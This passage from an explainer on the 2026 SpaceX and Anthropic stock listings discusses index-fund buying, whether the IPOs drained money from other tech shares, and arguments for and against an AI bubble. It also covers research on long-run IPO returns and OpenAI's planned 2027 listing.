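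Index funds will buy some of the new supply. Nasdaq updates its free-float figures every quarter, so a company's weight grows as more of its shares become tradable. If Nasdaq-100 funds buy a tenth of each release, as in Nasdaq's example, other investors must still be willing to hold the rest.

### Did the listings draw money from other technology shares?

Investors had to find $86 billion for SpaceX's offering in June and $93.5 billion for Anthropic's in November. Some of that money came from other AI investments. Gerstner said Altimeter had reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure, such as chipmakers and data centre builders, while asking for Anthropic shares.

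The broader fall in technology shares is harder to attribute to Anthropic. NPR reported that by the morning Anthropic's shares began trading, the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% from early October. The fall started before Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Investors had known since June that an IPO was coming and could have sold shares early to raise cash for it, but they had other reasons to sell. Janice Quek, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, told NPR that people were worried about an AI bubble, how companies were financing AI, and whether the investment would pay off.

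Nasdaq's example implies that the companies in the Nasdaq-100 were worth about $18 trillion in March, as counted in the index. An 11% fall from that level would be almost $2 trillion, about 20 times what the public paid for Anthropic's shares. Anthropic's IPO is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though it could still have contributed, because modest sales can lower the price of a whole market.

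Share prices after 19 November support the same conclusion. Anthropic fell below its offer price within days, during what Parekh calls a broader pullback in AI shares. If investors had mainly been swapping other AI shares for Anthropic, its price should have held up better as the others fell. A general loss of confidence in AI is a simpler explanation for both falls.

Anthropic's IPO could also have affected other shares by changing investors' mood. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned before the sale that a weak offering could hurt confidence in AI shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Trading was weak in the first week, although the offering itself was not.

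A more certain transfer will happen on 21 December, when the index funds buy $12 billion of Anthropic shares. They will have to sell about 1.5% of their other holdings to pay for them, unless they receive new money from savers.

### The arguments for and against a bubble

A strong argument that the listings show a bubble is that the share prices depend on years of rapid growth. Even on fairly generous assumptions about profit, Anthropic would have to increase its revenue by roughly 50% a year for five years to give investors who bought at early December prices an ordinary return. SpaceX would need similar growth. Some of their revenue also comes from companies that finance or supply each other, so a fall in confidence in one company could spread quickly to the others.

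The timing of the sales adds to the concern. A company's leaders know more about it than outsiders, and they prefer to sell shares when the price is high. The economists Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler studied the US market from 1928 to 1997 and found that companies issued more shares relative to debt just before years of poor stock market returns. Two record share sales within six months fit that pattern. But both companies would have needed cash even if their share prices had been low.

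Parekh criticises index funds, which buy shares regardless of price. If they put billions of dollars into an overvalued company, sceptical investors have less effect on its share price. Such buying probably explains only a small part of Anthropic's value. The Nasdaq-100 funds are likely to hold about 1% of its existing shares, and investors set a record offer price before those funds had to buy any.

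Defenders of the price cite growth. "We've never seen a company that's able to grow this fast", Andrew Rocco of the research firm Zacks told NPR. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, whereas many internet companies that listed in the late 1990s had hardly any revenue. Anthropic has also been short of computing capacity to serve Claude's paying customers.

AI companies do have products to sell, but a real business can still be overpriced. Cisco was a large and profitable supplier of internet equipment in 2000, when its shares peaked. The shares fell more than 80% over the next two and a half years and did not pass their old record until December 2025.

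Gerstner calls Anthropic's IPO one of the best ways to invest in AI applications, and expects more from applications than from infrastructure. But the two are linked, because if businesses find that AI is worth less than it costs them, both Anthropic and its chip suppliers lose revenue.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly businesses will adopt AI and how much they will pay for it. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, compared AI adoption with that of radios and washing machines. Radios went from about 10% to 90% of US homes within a decade, while washing machines took several decades. Growth of 50% a year for five years would roughly match the radio's path. If adoption is closer to the washing machine's, Anthropic could become a very successful company and still disappoint people who bought at $120.

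By one measure, investors were also less euphoric than in the dot-com bubble. In 1999 and 2000, the average US IPO rose about 65% on its first day, according to Jay Ritter's data. SpaceX gained 19% and Anthropic 17%, close to the long-run average of about 19%. But both companies were so large that a 65% gain would have added more than $700 billion to Anthropic's value and more than $1.1 trillion to SpaceX's.

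Anthropic's fall below $83 is further evidence against simple euphoria, since some investors thought the shares cost too much. News about the business does not easily explain the rebound of nearly 50% in six trading days, which may reflect scarce shares, buying by index funds, a recovering market or changing opinions about AI. Such swings show that investors were very uncertain about Anthropic's value, which is common in a bubble but also normal for a young company whose profits lie mostly in the future.

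### How have earlier IPOs performed?

Shares in newly listed companies have generally done worse than other shares over the following years. Ritter's 1991 study, the best known on this, covered 1,526 US companies that listed between 1975 and 1984. In the three years after their first day of trading, their shares returned 34% on average, while shares in established companies of similar size in the same industries returned 62%.

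A second study, by Ritter and Tim Loughran in 1995, covered US companies that listed from 1970 to 1990. Their shares returned about 5% a year over five years, compared with about 12% for similar companies that had not issued shares. One explanation is that companies choose to list when investors are too optimistic about their industry.

Later research was more encouraging for large companies. In 1997 Alon Brav and Paul Gompers compared 934 IPOs by companies backed by venture capital with 3,407 by companies that were not. The poor returns came mainly from the smallest companies without venture backing. Small, fast-growing companies that had not recently listed did about as badly, so the cause may have been the type of company rather than the IPO.

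The internet boom is a worse precedent. Most US companies that listed in 1999 and 2000 were losing money, and by Ritter's figures their shares lost about half their value in the next three years. Those companies were also much smaller than Anthropic and SpaceX and had far less revenue.

These averages are a weak guide to two companies worth more than a trillion dollars each. Almost every company in the samples was thousands of times smaller, and no earlier company had listed at this size in the United States. Anthropic has venture backing and billions of dollars in revenue, which puts it closer to the groups that did better. But rare huge gains lifted the average return of earlier IPOs, and Anthropic's buyers cannot count on one. A small company can grow a hundredfold, but Anthropic would be worth more than $100 trillion if it did that.

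The research does support caution about when to buy. Ritter measures returns from the close of the first day of trading, by which time many buyers have already paid more than the offer price. Most individuals never receive the first-day gain, so it shouldn't count when judging from past IPOs whether to buy shares on the exchange.

### OpenAI's wait

OpenAI has said it intends to go public, but it plans no listing before 2027. Parekh expects it to list that year and to follow SpaceX and Anthropic into the Nasdaq-100 by the same fast route.

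The delay could mean that OpenAI expects a worse reception than Anthropic had, but the date alone is weak evidence of that. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March, so it can afford to wait. Listing later also lets it see how investors respond to Anthropic's first results as a public company.

If OpenAI waits, it may have to sell its shares while Anthropic's lock-ups are ending. From January to May 2027, holders will become free to sell at least 5.7 billion Anthropic shares, worth about $680 billion at $120 each. Even if they sell only a tenth, OpenAI would be competing with them for buyers' money.
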